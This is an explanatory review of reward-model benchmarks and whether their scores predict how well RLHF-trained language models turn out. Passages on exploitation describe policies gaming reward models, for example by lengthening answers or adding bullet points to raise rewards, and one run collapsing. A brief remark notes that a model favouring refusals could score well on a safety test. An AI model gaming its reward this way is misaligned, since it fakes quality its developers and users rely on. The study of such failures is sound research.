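Easy accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which the correct answer has the richer style, and hard accuracy on the three in which the incorrect answer does. In the chat prompts, a hard comparison can pair a correct answer of 40 tokens with an incorrect one of nearly 500. A reward model that always chose the richer style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100 on easy, 50 on normal and 0 on hard. Its average would be 50, the same as for guessing every time, so the average alone does not reveal a bias towards style.

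Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9 on easy, 71.9 on normal and 42.1 on hard. It often scores the correct answer higher when the styles match, but when the wrong answer has the richer style, it scores that one higher more often than not. ArmoRM scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench but higher on hard, at 55.8. Liu, Yao and colleagues give an example from a third classifier, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

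A reward model's mathematics score can depend heavily on which answers it has to compare. The first Skywork 27B model scored 96.1 on RewardBench's Reasoning section, so it must have scored at least 92.2 on the mathematics half. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) reports that the same model scored 59.2 on RM-Bench's mathematics problems. The two benchmarks draw on the same pool of prompts, but RewardBench pairs a reference solution with a language model's wrong one, so differences in the writing may reveal which is correct.

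The bias comes at least partly from the training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the v0.2 Skywork pairs. It scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4, almost matching the 27B model. They then reweighted the training pairs based on each pair's estimated effect on the model's RM-Bench results, and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and the average barely moved. The new model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, because the weights were based on RM-Bench, and the score there fell by 1.4 points.

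Other developers' classifiers still have the problem. Miao and colleagues trained several on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. The best overall model averaged 71.1 on RM-Bench but scored 43.0 on its hard subset.

The best average score on RM-Bench nevertheless rose from 70.1 at launch to 96.0 within nine months. Before the second Skywork series, the highest average that Liu and colleagues (2025) list is 83.9, from a version of RM-R1, a judge that reasons in writing. The Skywork 8B classifier trained on 26 million pairs then averaged 92.8. The version trained on 40 million averaged 96.0, with 97.6 on easy, 96.9 on normal and 93.5 on hard. A classifier can therefore overcome the bias toward style with enough well-chosen data, and RM-Bench no longer leaves much room to separate the best models.

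### Classifiers and DPO models trained on the same data

RM-Bench also seems to contradict RewardBench on which kind of reward model works better. On RewardBench, the best classifier scored far higher than the best DPO model. Liu, Yao and colleagues instead compared 13-billion-parameter models of both kinds trained on the same preference data, and the DPO models scored higher every time.

| Training data | Classifier | DPO model | DPO model without its reference model |
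|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

These results are compatible because RewardBench compared the best released models of each kind, which differed in base model and training data. Classifiers also filled the first 13 places on RM-Bench, where the best DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 64.8. The paired results suggest that DPO gets more out of a given dataset, at least for these four older datasets, but that developers had trained their classifiers on better data. Among the top 20 models, SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy (69.4) and the lowest easy accuracy (57.5), so it was biased towards plainer answers.

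### Where the points went on RewardBench 2

Precise Instruction Following, Math and Factuality accounted for most of the roughly 20-point drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. About four-fifths of the points that INF-ORM missed on RewardBench 2 were in these three domains. The drop varied a lot between models. InternLM2-20B-Reward fell 34 points, from 90.2 to 56.3, while the 40M Skywork model fell 11.

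Scores held up in the domains closest to the old benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 93.0 on Safety and 89.9 on Chat Hard in RewardBench. In RewardBench 2 it scored 96.9 on Safety and 91.7 on Focus, which follows the same design as most of Chat Hard. The RewardBench 2 prompts were chosen to avoid overlap, and each had three wrong answers instead of one, so memorised test items can't explain these scores. The model had learned to reject answers to a slightly different question, but this skill did not extend to checking constraints or mathematics. The Safety result is weaker evidence, because a model that favoured refusals would also do well there.

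### When the benchmarks agree

The results for Ai2's own models are much more favourable to RewardBench. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues had trained, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.97 with RewardBench 2 and at 0.98 with RM-Bench, which suggests that the three tests are nearly interchangeable.

The correlations are so high partly because the 17 models differ enormously in quality. Three are deliberately bad models trained on reversed labels, with RewardBench scores of 21.9, 54.2 and 67.9. Without them, the correlation with RewardBench 2 falls to 0.90 and the correlation with RM-Bench to 0.69. A simple model shows why the range matters. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general quality, with standard deviation $q$ across the group, and an unrelated part specific to that benchmark, with standard deviation $e$. The correlation between two benchmarks is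 then

$$r=\frac{q^2}{q^2+e^2}$$

With $e=3$ points, the correlation is 0.96 for a group of models whose quality varies by $q=15$. On the same benchmarks, it falls to 0.31 for a group of similar models with $q=2$.

Among the 14 older open classifiers that score above 90 on RewardBench in the survey by Liu and colleagues (2025), the correlation between RewardBench and RM-Bench scores is almost exactly zero. The narrow range of their RewardBench scores can't fully explain this, because those scores still have a correlation of 0.85 with RewardBench 2. The two RewardBench versions test some of the same skills, and the Skywork pairs, which many of the models' developers used, improve scores on both without helping on RM-Bench. RewardBench is therefore good at separating poor reward models from decent ones, but near the top it mostly predicts results on tests that resemble it.

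### Social bias

Some properties barely follow the benchmark score even across a wide range of models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 24 models with RewardBench scores from 47.8 to 95.0. Higher-scoring models were better at picking safe and morally acceptable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They also more often scored a sentence contradicting a racial (0.56) or religious (0.52) stereotype above one repeating it. For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance with only 24 models.

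An overall bias score can hide this difference. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 looked neutral overall, scoring the stereotypical sentence higher in about 51% of pairs, but it did so in 64% of gender pairs and only 43% of race pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. The favourable results for race and religion may come more from the base models than from what RewardBench measures, because the correlations disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models from the same base-model family.

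## Training experiments on whether a higher score gives a better language model

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several finished answers, but they are much less reliable for predicting which reward model will train the best language model. In the experiments so far, training with very low-scoring reward models produced bad language models, but among decent reward models a higher score brought little or no benefit. How well the reward model suited the language model being trained mattered more than its score.

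### Blind votes on nine trained models

The most direct test is to train copies of one language model with different reward models and compare the results. Frick, Li and colleagues did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) with nine popular reward models, most of them high scorers on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. For each prompt, the team took the answer a reward model scored highest as the chosen answer and one from a random place in its ranking as the rejected answer. They used the same random places for every reward model. They then trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's set of pairs with DPO.

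Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes on these copies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Change from untrained Llama | 95% interval of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 | 1194–1212 |
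| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 | 1181–1198 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released) | 1178 | 0 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 | 1163–1180 |

The 27B Skywork model scored 93.8 on RewardBench, among the highest scores at the time, but the policy trained with it did no better than Llama without that training. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 43 points higher than the Skywork policy in human voting, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with human votes.

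This result doesn't show that a higher RewardBench score makes a reward model worse. The experiment covered only nine models, all fairly good, and many neighbouring intervals overlap. The bottom four policies are indistinguishable from the untrained model. Arena votes measure what people like in everyday conversation, while much of RewardBench tests refusals and buggy code. Several members of the Berkeley team had helped develop the Athene models, but this is unlikely to have affected the result because the voting was blind.

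The training method also limits how far the result applies. In this experiment the language model wrote all its answers before training began, so it could not adapt them to a reward model's weaknesses. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO, which scores new answers throughout training, may need a reward model with different qualities.

The team used the experiment to build their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which a program can check for correctness. PPE scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes on the trained models, and accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes was the best single predictor. The 0.77 is probably too high, because the team compared many measures on the same nine models and some would correlate well by chance.

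Liu, Yao and colleagues, who developed RM-Bench to separate correctness from style, also reported that its scores correlated better with policy performance than RewardBench's did. They compared the benchmark scores of four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, with the mathematics, code and safety results of the four policies trained against them with PPO. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51), so neither is statistically significant. The p-values are consistent with a sample of twelve points, one for each policy in each area, and points from the same policy aren't independent. The team also used RM-Bench's hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but its normal accuracy for code, which may have raised RM-Bench's correlation.

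### Picking the best of 16 answers

Scores predict best-of-N results much better. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 chat model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, some of them on mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. Of the six domains, Factuality was the best predictor. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

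Best-of-16 sampling is the use most like the benchmark, since the reward model only has to rank existing answers. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which raises any correlation. Among nine similar models that Ai2 also used for PPO, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is 0.71, and it falls to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model.

The team also tried three stronger language models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that choosing among them revealed little about the reward model. The 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak language model, and a better reward model may help a strong language model less.

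### With PPO, a threshold and then a plateau

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
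| Tulu base, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies differ by only 1.2. With $x$ for the benchmark score and $y$ for the policy's result, the correlation among the nine is

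$$r=\frac{\sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum(x-\bar x)^2\,\sum(y-\bar y)^2}}=\frac{-4.8}{\sqrt{282\times1.22}}\approx-0.26$$

The negative correlation is weak evidence that higher scores lead to worse policies, because there are only nine reward models and the results fall in a narrow range. Two of the nine had the same base model, data and settings, yet the policies trained with them differed by 0.8 points. The original RewardBench predicts the results no better, with a correlation of −0.10 for these nine models.

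Adding the three reward models trained on reversed labels raises the correlation with RewardBench 2 from −0.26 to 0.88. The weakest of them scored 6.1, and training with it lowered the policy's score to 38.0, well below its starting point. The correlation of 0.88 comes from the gap between bad reward models and adequate ones, so it doesn't show that each extra point on the benchmark helps. For this policy, the threshold separating the two groups lies somewhere between 41 and 50 on RewardBench 2.

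Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint, chosen from several training settings. This may hide differences between reward models, for example if one works well at first but later makes the policy much worse.

### The lineage effect

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, produced one of the worst results in training. The policy trained with it reached 54.5, only 0.4 points above its score before this training, even though the reward model was the best of the 17 at picking from 16 answers. The reward model was built on Meta's Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the policy was one of Ai2's Tulu versions.

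One of the nine Tulu-based reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes as this Llama-based model. It scored 68.0, and its policy reached 60.4. Switching only the base model from Tulu to Llama raised the benchmark score by 4.6 points and lowered the trained policy's score by 5.9. The other two Llama-based reward models also did badly, and retraining with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

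A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO also hurt performance, though less. Two Tulu-based reward models were trained only on the Skywork pairs, while PPO used prompts from Ai2's own mixture. The policies trained with these reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5.

Without the three reward models with reversed labels, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results across the remaining 14 is −0.72. The highest-scoring of these 14 produced the worst policy. Ai2 tested only one starting policy and did not establish why lineage matters. The effect may be smaller in other model families or with other algorithms.

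### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 2, 0 and −2, and another scores them 0.02, 0 and −0.02. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the second gives a training signal 100 times weaker. Some algorithms rescale the scores to correct for this.

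The spread also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate a benchmark's answers well, since they come from many language models, but barely distinguish between answers from a single policy.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Shang and colleagues analysed a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers. In the simplest case, training changes the logit of an answer $y$, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

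$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. An answer gains when it scores above the average, and it gains faster if it is already common. If two answers both score well below the average, training pushes both down, so it usually matters little which of them the reward model ranks higher. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes are mostly harmless too.

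Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.46, and the mediocre answer's logit grows roughly 260 times faster than the best answer's, so the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, it would be less accurate, but the policy would move directly towards the best answer.

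Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy. A reward model gets credit for a prompt if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\}$$

where $y^+$ is the right answer, the $y_k^-$ are the wrong ones and $\bar V(x)$ is an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. A ranking error no longer counts if every wrong answer scores below the average. The measure has to be computed separately for each policy, since the average depends on what the policy writes.

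The team tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. It usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the rank correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. The main experiments treated the reward model ArmoRM's scores as the true measure of quality, which is convenient but imperfect. The team found similar patterns with a GPT model as the judge.

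A third problem is that the policy changes during training, while the benchmark's answers stay fixed. A test with 1,865 prompts could easily miss a reward model flaw that affects one answer in a thousand. But if the policy produces such an answer during training, it gets a high reward and learns to write more answers like it. Frick and colleagues found signs that a reward model's weakest area matters most. Its scores in its weaker categories of prompt predicted the human votes better than its average score did.

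### Reward models that policies learn to exploit

Larger reward models seem harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an NVIDIA report on reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of four sizes on the same 82,000 pairs. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 93.2 at 14 billion, 93.6 at 32 billion and 95.2 at 72 billion. The team then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

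The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the highest style-corrected score on ArenaHard, an automatic test of chat quality. The policy trained with the 7B reward model increased its rewards by writing longer answers, and much of its apparent gain disappeared after the style correction. The 72B reward model's policy also scored about 3 points higher on a 2025 mathematics competition, while programming results differed by less than a point.

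The reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the best policy, but size and score rose together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but that the top scorer did not always produce the best one. They suspect that score gains above 90 matter less than resistance to exploitation.

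With the 7B reward model, a combination of changes to the training technique, including limits on extreme rewards, extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps and raised the language model's ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. The 72B reward model worked about as well without these changes.

Generative judges with similar scores can also have opposite effects on the policies they train. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason before its verdict, with the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B scored 88.5 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 converted to pairs, and they were within a point of each other on two other tests. The team then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

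Lai and colleagues measured how often judges pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it uses bullet points. A policy trained by a judge that rewards bullet points can learn to add them instead of sympathy. To detect this "spurious correctness", they had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B's explanations failed this check in 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

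The team then trained its own judges. Rewarding an 8B judge only for correct verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7 to 89.2, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its explanation were right gave a similar accuracy, 89.8, and raised the policy's average to 59.7.

Across all the judges tested, the policies' results had a correlation of 0.38 with accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason. The gap depends heavily on the one collapsed policy. For the other six judges, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.66 and 0.81, respectively. The judges' explanations still seem to add information, but six judges are too few to say how much.

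### Choosing a reward model in practice

A general benchmark may also miss what a particular use requires. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what an individual user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's known wishes and one that avoided meeting them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

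Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best result in any subject area, 75.9%. The 8B Skywork-V2 classifier, which leads on RewardBench 2, scored between 66.6% and 71.9%, and the much older InternLM2-7B beat it in two of the three areas. In the main test the reward models did not see the user's profile, so they could succeed only where personal wishes overlapped with general preferences. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark predict both best-of-N and PPO results better than scores on earlier benchmarks do. But they judged those results by the same kind of personal criteria that their benchmark uses, which favours it.

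Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that usually prefers wrong answers will train the policy to write them, as the experiment with reversed labels showed. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. They consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a ready-made reward model for best-of-N sampling. For PPO, they advise developers to train their own reward model with a top-scoring model's data and settings instead of using the released model. They recommend starting from a base model in the policy's own lineage and using prompts like those that PPO will use.
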